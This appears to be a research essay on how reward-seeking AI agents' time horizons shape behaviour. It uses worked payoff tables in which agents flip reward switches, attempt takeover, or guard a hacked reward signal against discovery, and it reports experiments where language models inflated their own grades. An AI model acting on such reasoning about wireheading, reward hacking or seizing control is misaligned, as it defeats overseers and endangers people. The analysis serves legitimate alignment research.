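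Discounting with γ close to 1 falls between the two. Multiplying the discounted return by (1−γ) gives a weighted average of all future rewards, with more weight on earlier ones. As γ approaches 1, the weights even out and the result approaches the long-run average. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) relies on the fact that the best policy under a γ close enough to 1 is also nearly the best for the average. If an agent returns to its starting point with probability 1−γ after every step, instead of ceasing to exist, its long-run average reward exactly equals (1−γ) times the discounted return. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses this to turn questions about one objective into questions about the other.

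### Why some agents keep to their plans

An agent's discounting is *time-consistent* if, when the time comes, the agent still wants to do what it planned, unless it has learned something new. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of inconsistent discounting, in which people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

*Hyperbolic* discounting produces this reversal. It multiplies a reward that is d days away by 1/(1+κd), where κ sets how steep the discount is. With κ at 0.2, tomorrow's $110 is worth $91.70 today, which is less than the $100 available now. Seen from thirty days earlier, the $110 is worth $15.30 and the $100 only $14.30. The extra day reduces a reward's value much more between today and tomorrow than between day 30 and day 31.

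Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's value by γ for each day of delay, so an extra day reduces the value by the same proportion whenever it falls. With γ at 0.9, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so the agent prefers $100 today. Viewed from thirty days earlier, both sums are smaller by the same factor, so the agent still prefers the $100. With γ at 0.95, it would prefer the $110 on both dates.

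Lattimore and Hutter proved that discounting is time-consistent exactly when an agent's later weights are its original weights all multiplied by the same positive number. Multiplying them this way doesn't change which option ranks highest. Exponential discounting meets this condition because moving forward one step divides every remaining weight by γ. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't, because moving forward raises the weights of near rewards by a larger factor than those of distant ones. The economist Robert Strotz had already shown in 1955 that if the weight depends only on how far away the reward is, only exponential discounting is time-consistent.

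An inconsistent agent can end up with no reward at all. In an example from the same paper, an agent can cash in at any step, for a reward of 1/2 immediately, 2/3 after waiting one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to rewards at the present step and the next, and ignores all later ones. It compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it decides to wait once and then cash in. At the next step it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 after one more wait, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and never receives anything. An agent with γ at 0.9 would wait exactly twice, because at the outset 3/4 after two steps is worth 0.61 to it, against 0.60 for waiting once and 0.58 for waiting three times. Lattimore and Hutter add that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have this problem, presumably because most games don't have rewards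 arranged in this way.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) shows the same failure in a small simulation. At every step, an agent that knew exactly how its world worked could take a reward of 4, or work for six steps without reward and then receive 1,000. Each run lasted 200 steps. Agents with exponential discounting never departed from their plans, although those with a low γ always took the 4. For hyperbolic discounting, Lamont and colleagues tried values of κ from 1.0 to 3.0. When κ was 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 now and start on the six steps straight afterwards, so it finished with 792 when it could have had 33,000. At all the other values tested, the agent was either steadily patient or steadily impatient. Whether hyperbolic discounting makes a plan collapse therefore depends on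 the rewards on offer. The simulation used approximate planning, so its exact cut-off values matter less than the pattern.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks hyperbolic discounting is normal in people and animals, and says the experimental evidence for it is widely, though not universally, accepted. In *Motivation must be momentary* (2006), he argues that it turns a person into something like a series of competing selves. The self that makes a resolution has reason to outwit the self that will be tempted to break it, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that knows it is about to become short-sighted may benefit from giving something up to commit itself in advance. An exponential discounter has no such reason, because its later self will agree with its present preferences.

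An agent can keep to its plans even if its horizon changes. For example, it could give a reward at step t, counted from its first step, a weight of 1/t². This is an example of *power* discounting, which Lamont and colleagues list as time-consistent. The agent becomes more far-sighted with age, because the relative difference in weight between two dates a hundred steps apart shrinks as both get later. An observer who saw an AI system's plans lengthen over the months therefore could not conclude that its goals had changed.

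### An episode as a short life

An agent that wants the undiscounted sum over an episode is also time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter call this *fixed lifetime* discounting. Rewards before a fixed date count fully and later ones don't count, so the agent never has a reason to revise its plan. The agent that kept putting off collecting its reward also had a cut-off, but that cut-off moved forward with each step.

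An agent that cares only about the current episode gives up reward early in the episode whenever this brings more reward later in it, so it isn't a momentary hedonist. Redwood Research describes such goals as myopic, which they are compared with a wish for power decades from now. But Lamont and colleagues use the same word for an agent that takes 4 now and ignores the 1,000 six steps away, which an episode-bounded agent would do only if the episode was about to end. Within an episode, it is even more patient than many forward-looking hedonists. Offered 10 units of reward now or 11 units fifty steps later, an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99 takes the 10, because the 11 are worth only 6.7 to it. An episode-bounded agent waits for the 11 if at least fifty steps remain.

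The episode-bounded agent is better described as a lifetime hedonist whose life lasts one episode. It gives equal weight to each step, just as Sidgwick gave equal weight to each moment of a life. As the episode goes on, the agent has fewer steps left to plan for, and at the last step it behaves exactly like a momentary hedonist.

The comparison has one weakness. Midnight isn't really the end, because the same model will go on to another episode, and other copies of it may already be in the middle of their own. The episode-bounded agent therefore resembles someone who expects to wake up tomorrow but doesn't think of the person who wakes up as themselves. Some scholars have attributed a similar view to the Cyrenaics, in which each self lasts only a moment. The agent's idea of whose reward matters limits its concern as much as its attitude to time does.

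### Three settings that a human life fuses together

The question of whose pleasure counts hardly arises for a human hedonist. A human life is a single stream of pleasures and pains that ends at death, so we only need to ask how far ahead the person looks. But a model can run as a thousand copies at once. γ sets how much an agent cares about future reward, so it can't determine whether a reward-seeker cares about the reward another copy is earning now.

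A description of a reward-seeker therefore has to specify how far ahead reward counts, how much delay reduces its weight, and whose reward counts. These can vary independently. One agent might care about the reward of every copy of the model but only over the next minute, while another might care only about its own reward but for as long as it exists. Parfit's Proximus argued that limiting concern to the near future is no more arbitrary than limiting it to oneself, and a reward-seeker could have either limit without the other.

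To decide whose reward counts, Redwood Research asks which actions are *terminal allies* of the present one, meaning they unconditionally work towards the same thing. An *on-episode reward-seeker* cares only about reward on the current episode, so its allies are all the actions that share that reward, even if they come from different copies of the model whose work the developer rewards together. A *beyond-episode reward-seeker* also cares about reward on other episodes, for example those of every copy of the model. In a *return-on-the-action seeker*, each action aims only at the return that training credits to it, so no other action is its ally.

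| Type of seeker | How far ahead reward counts | How much delay reduces it | Whose reward counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-episode | To the end of the episode | Not at all | Every action that shares reward on the episode |
| Beyond-episode | Past the end of the episode, perhaps without limit | Anywhere from not at all to steeply | Other episodes too, perhaps those of all copies |
| Return-on-the-action | As far as the rewards that training credits to the action | By the γ in the training calculation | One action |

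These are idealised cases, and Redwood Research expects real systems to blur them. The beyond-episode row is the vaguest because it covers both a system that cares a little about its next task and one that wants all the reward that any copy will ever receive. Arguments that rely on a beyond-episode seeker usually rely on one with particular settings. The on-episode row is also slightly simplified. Redwood Research uses "reward on the episode" only where a single reward arrives at the end, as is usual for language models. The undiscounted sum is the natural extension to episodes with several rewards.

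Redwood Research argues that a single action can have a goal of its own, even if the action is only one word of text, because the system only has to behave as though each action's goal were its own return. The system can reuse most of its reasoning instead of working out afresh what is best for each action. Redwood still thinks the limits on computation make this kind of goal somewhat less likely when actions are that small.

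### When different goals lead to the same behaviour

Suppose a language model takes 500 steps to write a program and then receives a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, with no reward before then. Without discounting, an action's return is the sum of the rewards that follow it, so every action has the same return, which equals the reward on the whole episode. A return-on-the-action seeker chooses each action only for that action's return, but here that means trying to make the program pass at every step, so it behaves exactly like an on-episode reward-seeker.

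A beyond-episode reward-seeker may behave in the same way. If nothing the model does while writing the program can affect reward on other episodes, that reward adds the same amount to every option, as past pain did in Parfit's hospital. A momentary hedonist, by contrast, has nothing to gain from any of the first 499 steps, so a model that works steadily towards a passing program isn't acting on a desire for the present step's reward alone, though it may be acting on habits from training.

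*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that if every episode has the same length, discounting a single final reward doesn't change which way of acting is best, because it shrinks the reward by the same factor whatever the agent does. If an episode can end early, the discounted return is γ (the discount factor) to the power T when the agent succeeds at step T, and 0 when it fails, so an agent that wants this return prefers to finish quickly. Suppose a hasty approach takes 10 steps and works 80 per cent of the time, while a careful one takes 40 steps and works 90 per cent of the time. With γ at 0.99, the hasty approach is worth 0.72 and the careful one 0.60. With γ at 1, each approach is worth its chance of success, so the careful one is better.

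The goals don't necessarily differ when rewards arrive throughout an episode, either. The return on a late action leaves out earlier rewards, but the action can't change those, so with no discount the action with the highest return still gives the episode the largest total. Redwood Research notes that with exponential discounting, the agent at each step is happy to hand control to the agent at the next. This is because exponential discounting is time-consistent, meaning that the agent ranks the remaining options in the same order at every step. An agent that cares at each step only about the return on its current action can therefore behave like a single forward-looking hedonist. If training credited rewards hyperbolically, the agent's preferences at different steps would conflict, much like those of Ainslie's selves.

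The goals do lead to different choices when training judges different actions by different standards. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), an overseer rates individual actions by how good their long-term effects seem likely to be, and training adds each rating to the return on that action. Suppose the third action could gain an approval of 1 through a choice that lowers the fourth action's approval by 2, and neither approval counts toward the return on the other action. A return-on-the-action seeker would make that choice, but an agent seeking the most total approval over the episode would not. Smaller conflicts can arise by accident, for example when a training algorithm caps how much any single action can change. If training includes no such conflicts, on-episode and return-on-the-action seekers earn the same reward throughout, so a developer couldn't tell from their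 scores which kind had emerged.

### Agents that follow value estimates

Many learning systems don't work out the sum of future rewards each time they choose. They learn an estimate of how good each situation is and move towards situations with high estimates. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The learning rule compares what the mouse found with what it expected:

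δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimate for the sound, r is the reward that follows and V(s′) is the estimate for the situation after the sound. At first both estimates are 0 and the cheese brings a reward of 1, so δ is 1 and the estimate for the sound rises. After that, the mouse is drawn to the sound itself. Reward changed the estimate, but the mouse can follow the estimate without having any idea of reward.

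Steven Byrnes applies a version of this to human thought in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*. He proposes that the brain contains a critic, trained by past rewards, that judges whether each thought is a good idea. He calls the resulting signal *valence*. If the idea of opening a window gets positive valence, the thought persists and the person may open the window. If it gets negative valence, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. Valence differs from pleasure. A cold person may be motivated by the thought of going upstairs for a sweater, even though climbing the stairs isn't enjoyable, because the thought includes the warmth to come.

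This is very close to the "motivation by pleasant thoughts" theory, which Brandt suspected was true by definition for preferences. Byrnes likewise thinks his own claim, that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence, should feel "almost tautological". If someone did something, something must have moved them to do it, even if only the idea of getting it over with.

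Neither theory supports the claim that an agent will seek reward, because the thought with the highest valence may be about litter in a bin. The γ used to train the critic affects how strongly past rewards shaped the estimates, but it doesn't fix how far ahead the agent's goals lie, because the thoughts with high estimates may be about any period. To show that such an agent seeks reward, we would have to show that the thought of reward itself has a high estimate. People can form that thought. Byrnes points out that they can imagine how motivated they would feel in some situation. But he distinguishes this imagined valence from the real valence of the thought they are having, and only the real valence determines whether the thought stays.

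A good objection to drawing the line so sharply is that training pushes the critic's estimates towards the reward that actually follows. If the estimates were accurate for every possible plan, including untried ones such as holding down the trainer's button, an agent that followed them would do just what a reward-seeker does. The difference still matters because real estimates come from limited experience, and may be low for a plan that would bring a great deal of reward.

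Much of what Ainslie describes is Brandt's theory, though his title could suggest momentary hedonism. He asks the reader to imagine a bet that pays ten years' income for holding one's breath until passing out, and costs half a year's income on failure. The prize is huge and there is no danger, yet few people could be sure of resisting the urge to breathe. He says that any plan, however far-reaching, has to pass through "the narrow neck of present willingness". He goes further than Brandt in thinking that people are also oriented towards maintaining their present mood, and that expectations move them only by affecting it.

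De Font-Reaulx proposes that an agent that follows estimates is aiming at something other than reward. He compares reward signals with signals from the eye, which help the brain estimate how far away a tree is. That estimate is about the tree, not the signals. In the same way, he suggests, natural reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, that the mind is trying to estimate and increase. An agent like this would treat a reward signal it had manufactured for itself as misleading evidence, like an optical illusion whose cause it knew. He proposes this as a theory of people and animals, and accepts that in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning the reward that teaches the agent is also what it maximises. The theory also allows an agent's estimates to be wrong. If what matters to an agent is healthy eating but its reward signal responds to sugar,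 its estimates will settle on the wrong foods.

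## Which of these agents would take control of its own reward?

Suppose an agent can work honestly, flip a switch that gives it full reward until people notice, or attempt a takeover. Its preference depends on how far ahead it counts reward. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

- **Honest work** pays 0.8 at every step.
- **The switch** pays 1 a step for 10 steps. Then people notice and shut the agent down, and it gets 0 from then on.
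- **A takeover attempt** pays 0 for 100 steps. With probability 0.9 it then succeeds and pays 1 a step for good. Otherwise it pays 0 for good.

The agent knows all this, cares only about reward, and picks the option with the highest expected value. A momentary hedonist compares the options' values for the present step (0.8, 1 and 0) and flips the switch, which is worth 1. It doesn't care about the shutdown ten steps later.

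### Discounting with no end date

A reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1/(1−γ), so I multiply every value by (1−γ), which makes that stream worth 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Honest work is then worth 0.8. The switch gives a reward of 1 for the first 10 steps and nothing after, which is worth 1−γ¹⁰. A successful takeover gives the endless stream 100 steps late, which is worth γ¹⁰⁰, so the attempt is worth 0.9γ¹⁰⁰.

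| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Honest work | Switch | Takeover attempt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Switch |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.893 | about 0 | Switch |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.651 | about 0 | Work |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.329 | Work |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.814 | Takeover |

Flipping the switch beats working when 1−γ¹⁰ is more than 0.8, which means γ is less than about 0.851. Attempting takeover beats working when 0.9γ¹⁰⁰ is more than 0.8, which means γ is more than about 0.9988. So the agent flips the switch if its effective horizon is below about 7 steps, works honestly if it is between about 7 and 850, and attempts takeover if it is longer.

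Working for some steps and then flipping the switch is worth a weighted average of these two options, so it can't be worth more than the better one.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every problem with a finite number of situations and actions has a threshold for the discount factor γ, above which a plan that is best under discounting also has the best long-run average reward. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) gives a simple example in which an agent can take a reward of 0.5 twice, or 0 and then 2. Taking 0.5 twice is better if γ is below 1/3, and waiting for the 2 is better if γ is above 1/3. How close the threshold is to 1 depends on the problem.

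### An episode with a fixed end

Now suppose the agent wants the undiscounted sum over an episode of T steps, and chooses once, at the start. Work is worth 0.8T. The switch is worth T in an episode of up to 10 steps and 10 in any longer one. The takeover attempt is worth nothing in an episode of up to 100 steps and 0.9(T−100) in any longer one.

When T is 12 steps, work brings a reward of 9.6 and the switch brings 10, so the agent flips the switch. When T is 13, work brings 10.4, so the agent works instead. Takeover beats work when 0.9(T−100) is more than 0.8T, which happens when T is more than 900. At 900 steps, both are worth 720.

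The episode has to be nine times as long as the attempt because the gain from success is small. During the attempt, the agent gives up 100 steps of honest work, which would have earned a reward of 80. After that, its expected reward is 0.9 a step, against 0.8 for work, so it needs another 800 steps to make up the 80. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the same trade-off for systems that can change the preferences of the people who reward them. Exerting influence takes time that the system could have spent earning reward, so it has an incentive to exert influence only if the later gain exceeds the reward it gives up. In one of the paper's examples, the system could exert influence within a single step, but this becomes worthwhile only from the third step.

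An agent that can change course during the episode behaves worse than the calculation suggests. It can work until 10 steps remain and then flip the switch. By the time people shut it down, the episode is over, so it loses no reward. This plan yields 0.8(T−10) + 10, or 0.8T + 2, which is more than honest work throughout yields for any T above 10. It also raises the episode length at which takeover becomes worthwhile from 900 steps to 920. So an episode-bounded agent in the middle range works honestly only until the last 10 steps. A discounting agent with no end date has no last steps to wait for, because its future is equally long at every step.

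### Equal weight on an endless future

If the agent gives equal weight to every step of an endless future, the totals for work and takeover are both infinite, so it has to compare running totals or long-run averages instead. After n steps, work has brought 0.8n and the takeover attempt an expected 0.9(n−100). Takeover is ahead after step 900, and its lead grows without limit. The long-run averages are 0.8 for work, 0 for the switch and an expected 0.9 for takeover. On either comparison, the agent attempts takeover, and it would do so even if the attempt took a million steps.

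When an agent starts depends on which comparison it uses. Each step of delay lowers the expected running total by 0.1, so an agent that goes by the running total starts at once. A finite delay doesn't change the long-run average, so an agent that goes by the average has no reason to start today and could keep putting it off.

If the chance of success falls to 0.75, none of these agents attempts takeover. A successful takeover gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so even an agent that doesn't mind waiting expects only 0.75 per step from the attempt, against 0.8 from work, however long its horizon. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses a more abstract framework to reach the related conclusion that the usefulness of power for many different goals predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

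### Danger doesn't rise steadily with time scope

In this example, lengthening an agent's horizon first makes it safer and then makes it dangerous. Developers who found an agent flipping the switch could stop it by making it care about the next 50 steps, but making it care about the next 5,000 would lead it to attempt takeover.

The agents that flip the switch are also different from the ones that attempt takeover. To an agent with γ at 0.999, flipping the switch is worth 0.010 and honest work 0.8, because by flipping it the agent would lose nearly all the future reward it cares about. A test that left the switch within reach would therefore detect short-sighted agents and miss far-sighted ones. Passing the test would suggest that an agent won't flip the switch, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agent has no interest in taking over.

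Economists have found similar reversals in problems about when to stop doing something. *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems* proves that more patience leads to later stopping in virtually any problem where the only choice is when to stop. But if the decision-maker can also influence events before stopping, more patience can lead to earlier stopping. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) finds that a mathematical measure of how much an action seeks power also depends on the discount rate.

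### Changing the assumptions

The range in which the agent works honestly depends on the payoffs. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. As before, an agent with a fixed episode chooses once, at the start.

| Assumption | Switch if γ is below | Takeover if γ is above | Switch if T is at most | Takeover if T is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.851 | 0.9988 | 12 | 900 |
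| Honest work pays 0.99 | 0.631 | Never | 10 | Never |
| Honest work pays 0.3 | 0.965 | 0.989 | 33 | 150 |
| The takeover attempt takes 10 steps | 0.851 | 0.988 | 12 | 90 |
| People notice the switch after 1,000 steps | 0.9984 | 0.9988 | 1,211 | 1,211 |

If the reward for honest work is 0.99 per step, a successful takeover would add only 0.01 per step, and the 10 per cent chance of failure outweighs this gain at every horizon. If the reward is 0.3, an agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps attempts takeover, though it works honestly when the reward is 0.8. If the reward is below about 0.16, no discounting agent works honestly, and agents go straight from flipping the switch to attempting takeover as γ rises past about 0.983.

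Shortening the attempt to 10 steps lowers the break-even episode length from 900 steps to 90. A more capable system might need a shorter attempt, so an agent could become dangerous without any change in its time scope. If people take 1,000 steps to notice the switch, the range in which a discounting agent works honestly almost disappears, and an agent with a fixed episode never prefers to work for the whole episode.

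No discount rate γ is therefore safe in itself. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves more generally that, for any behaviour that is best at one discount rate between 0 and 1, there are rewards that make the same behaviour best at another.

The example also assumes that preparing for takeover earns no reward. Suppose instead that the preparation looks like good work and earns 0.8 a step, perhaps because the agent's job is to acquire computers. The attempt is then worth 0.8 + 0.1γ¹⁰⁰, which is more than honest work for any γ above 0. The middle range disappears, although at a γ of 0.9 the advantage is only about 0.000003, which a real agent would hardly notice. *MONA* (2025), the paper on the training method of that name, makes this point about agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead. They can carry out a longer scheme if the preparation happens to be well rewarded in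 the short term, because they then only have to plan the last part. The paper describes this as unlikely in practice for schemes that are hard to find without planning.

The result also depends on the cap on reward. If a successful takeover gave a reward of 100 per step, an agent receiving 0.99 for honest work would attempt it at any γ above about 0.956. A cap makes sense for a reward signal with a fixed maximum, but not for an agent that wanted money or computers.

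### What the example leaves out

The agent in the example knows every probability and payoff, but real systems would have to estimate them, and small errors near a threshold can change the choice. Lamont and colleagues saw this in their simulation of an agent choosing between 4 now and 1,000 later. With γ at 0.4 or below it always took the 4, and with γ at 0.6 or above it always worked for the 1,000, but at 0.5 it switched erratically. Their agent also planned only 10 steps ahead. An agent that planned 50 steps ahead in the takeover example would consider only the unrewarded steps, however much it valued later reward.

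The example also leaves out the chance that developers replace the agent while it is working honestly. An agent that doesn't discount, but faces a 1 per cent chance after each step that replacement will end its reward, behaves like an agent with γ = 0.99, provided it can't affect that chance. But a successful takeover might remove the risk of replacement. The agent expects a total reward of 80 from working honestly until developers replace it. If it attempts takeover, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 steps and a 33 per cent chance of both lasting that long and succeeding. Takeover would therefore be worth attempting if success gave a reward of 1 a step for more than about 243 steps.

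Attitudes to risk also change the thresholds. Suppose an agent with a fixed episode values its total reward at the square root of that total, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. Takeover then beats work only when 0.9√(T−100) is more than √(0.8T), which requires an episode of more than 8,100 steps instead of 900. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to be cautious about resources for this reason. In its example, a sufficiently cautious AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance of being paid $394 to a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. But caution can also make a small, nearly certain theft more attractive, so an even more cautious AI might prefer to steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success.

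The example also leaves out learning and other agents. Its agent knows from the start what the switch does and works out the best plan, whereas a trained system would have habits from earlier situations and might never have tried the switch or considered a takeover. People might improve their defences during the 100 steps, or other copies of the system might help. If ten copies could complete the takeover in a tenth of the time, the break-even episode length would fall to 90 steps. Copies in different short episodes might also cooperate, which Redwood Research calls a serious concern.

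Finally, an agent may care about things besides reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent won't necessarily pursue it, because agents have several goals and may not sacrifice all the others for one. In an episode of 1,000 steps, takeover is worth 810 and honest work 800, so an objection to harming people that counted for more than 10 units of reward would stop the agent. With γ at 0.999 and no end date, the gain from takeover is about 14 units. For an agent that weights every step of an endless future equally, the expected gain grows by 0.1 a step without limit, so it would eventually exceed any fixed objection.

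## Is wanting reward now enough for wireheading?

Writers on wireheading often claim both that a capable reward-seeker will take control of its own reward signal when it can, and that it will then be harmless because it has nothing left to work for. It is hard to find one time scope that supports both claims. An agent that wants only present reward will flip a reward switch within reach, but it won't work towards a distant one. An agent patient enough to do that usually also has reason to care how long the reward will last.

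### A switch within reach

Wireheading takes its name from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) describes how rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for natural rewards such as food. Wanting pleasure now is enough to explain this, since each jolt gave pleasure immediately. A rat that foresaw starvation and wanted the most pleasure over its whole life would have stopped to eat.

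In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the artificial counterpart, a *delusion box*, which sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent choose what its sensors report. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem to one action and one reward. Their example is an agent that gets 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. Its action leads to a state of the world s, which includes both the chessboard and the agent's own sensors. A judge looks at the board and assigns a reward u(s). The agent receives

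r = d(u(s))

where d is whatever the sensors do to the judge's reward on the way. Working sensors pass it on unchanged, so d(x) = x. If the agent has rigged them to report a win every time, d(x) = 1 whatever the judge decides.

A reward-seeker picks the action with the highest expected r. If it predicts that rigging the sensors will bring full reward, it will do that rather than play chess, because winning is less certain. Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation in which the world could be in any of five conditions and the sensors in any of four modes: working, reversing the sign of the reward, stuck at −3, or stuck at 3, the highest possible reward. The agent could choose any of the 20 combinations, and it always chose one with the sensors stuck at 3.

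This result doesn't depend on time scope, because present reward, discounted future reward and lifetime reward are all equal when there is only one reward. Wanting only present reward is therefore enough for wireheading here, as is wanting reward over any longer period. Everitt and Hutter leave sequences of actions for later work.

In Everitt and Hutter's setting, wireheading depends on whether the agent wants the reward or what the reward is supposed to measure. An agent that wants a winning position on the board gains nothing from rigging its sensors, because the reward signal plays no part in its calculation. They compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives pleasant delusions to anyone who enters but makes them useless to the real world. A reward-seeker would enter, but an agent that wanted to change the real world would not. They also design an agent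 that treats reward as evidence of what the judge values. It may take an action only if the reward it expects to observe afterwards agrees with its beliefs about the judge's values. This rules out rigging the sensors, much as someone checking the fridge for milk shouldn't hold a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

Africa and Ting extend the result to many steps. They assume that reward lies between 0 and 1, that manipulating the signal always brings 1, that honest work brings at most some lower amount, and that manipulation is available in every situation. An agent that manipulates the signal at every step gets 1/(1−γ), the most that anyone could get. An agent that works honestly now, for at most 0.8 say, can get at most γ/(1−γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

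1/(1−γ) − [0.8 + γ/(1−γ)] = 0.2

The discount factor γ cancels out, so manipulation is better for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1.

Every reward-seeker therefore flips the switch if it is available, gives the maximum reward and has no later consequences. In the earlier takeover example, only short-sighted agents flipped it, because doing so led to a shutdown. The shutdown violated the assumption that manipulation is always available.

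### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested the idea on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, which the experimenters scored automatically against reference summaries. In each of 500 training rounds, a model produced an answer, received one reward, and had its weights adjusted.

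In the control condition, reward was the external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any extra grade inflation under selfgrade came from the grade's control over reward.

On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon earned a reward of about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Averaged over the runs, the self-graders' grades on summaries exceeded their true scores by about 0.92, compared with 0.55 in the honest condition, which means much of the overconfidence was present without any incentive. On film reviews, the gap for self-graders was only about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers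 right.

The horizon was a single round, because training didn't credit anything the model did in one round with reward from another. Africa and Ting call the full 500 rounds an episode, but in the sense used here each round was its own episode. A high grade in one round didn't reduce the reward in later rounds, so a model that wanted only the current round's reward and one that wanted the reward of all 500 would both have given themselves top marks. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two a model wanted.

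The high grades also don't show that the models wanted reward, since Turner's account, in which reward merely strengthens habits, fits them just as well. That account can explain the poor summaries too. Once every answer gets a grade close to 1, the reward barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones, so training can do little to improve them.

Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades to influence whether developers deploy them, even when the grades don't affect reward. Wanting reward in the present round would give a model no reason to do this. The model would have to care about something beyond the round, such as later reward or another goal.

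### A switch many steps away

Whether wanting reward now leads to wireheading depends on how far away the opportunity is. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.8 per step, and the agent can instead walk k steps to a switch, with no reward on the way. Once reached, the switch gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and nobody interferes. The switch is better than work for a discounting agent when γᵏ is more than 0.8, and for an agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum over an episode when the episode lasts more than 5k steps.

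| Steps to the switch | γ must be above | Effective horizon (steps) | Episode must be longer than (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any γ will do | Any | Any length will do |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 449 | 500 |

An agent that wants only present reward never takes a step in order to reach the wireheading switch, even when the switch is one step away. It might still get there by accident, or because each step along the way happens to give more reward than the alternatives. If one step covers an hour of work, breaking into the trainer's office might be a single action, which the agent would take if the reward arrived at the end of the hour.

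*AIXIjs* includes an early demonstration of an agent that goes to a switch. The agent explores a small grid, looking for a dispenser that gives reward. The switch is a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later observation comes with the largest reward the program can handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, and as soon as the tile is within six steps, it stops looking for the dispenser and heads straight for the tile.

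The demonstration shows that the agent cares about later reward, since an agent that cared only about its next reward would have had no reason to set off from six steps away. It doesn't show whether the agent is a forward-looking or a lifetime hedonist. The prize is so large that impatience hardly matters. Even if each step of delay cut a reward to a hundredth of its value, 10¹⁶ would still be worth about 10,000 from six steps away. The agent didn't set off earlier because it couldn't plan far enough ahead. The demonstration is also a single example with an agent programmed to maximise expected reward, so it shows what such an agent does but not whether training would produce one.

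Once its sensors are altered, the agent loses interest in doing anything useful, because every action brings the same enormous reward. This seems to support the second claim, that a wireheaded agent is harmless.

### The Lebowski theorem

The popular form of that claim is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who tweeted that no superintelligent AI "is going to bother with a task that is harder than ...". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The tweet dates from April 2018 at the latest, when Handelman (2018) reposted it in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek and as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries about a superintelligent AI fixated on making paperclips.

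Bach's joke works as an answer to Bostrom only if the paperclip maker wants its reward. If the machine wants paperclips, hacking its own counter is a bad plan, because that would produce no paperclips. This is the distinction Everitt and Hutter draw between wanting a state of the board and wanting the signal that indicates it.

*The Lebowski Theorem*, a post that tries to read arguments against existential risk from AI charitably, gives the serious version of this argument. On this view, an AI clever enough to kill everyone in pursuit of its goal would find it easier to bribe a human to change its source code, copy itself with a less demanding reward function, or fire gamma rays at its own memory until its reward counter reached the maximum. The most likely form of misalignment would therefore be wireheading that isn't catastrophic.

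The argument depends on which option is easier, but a reward-seeker cares about difficulty only if it reduces its reward. Easy hacks are a good reason to expect the agent to hack first, but we should expect it to stop there only if it has nothing more to gain after the hack.

Once a momentary hedonist receives the maximum reward at the present step, no action can improve its position. The same is true of a patient agent only if its future reward is already secure. If there is a 1 per cent chance at each step after the hack that somebody will discover it and cut off the reward for ever, and the agent can remove that risk by guarding the switch, it expects more future reward if it does so. It gives up no reward by guarding the switch, because the hacked signal stays at 1 whatever else the agent does.

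| γ | Expected return without guarding | Expected return with guarding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 |

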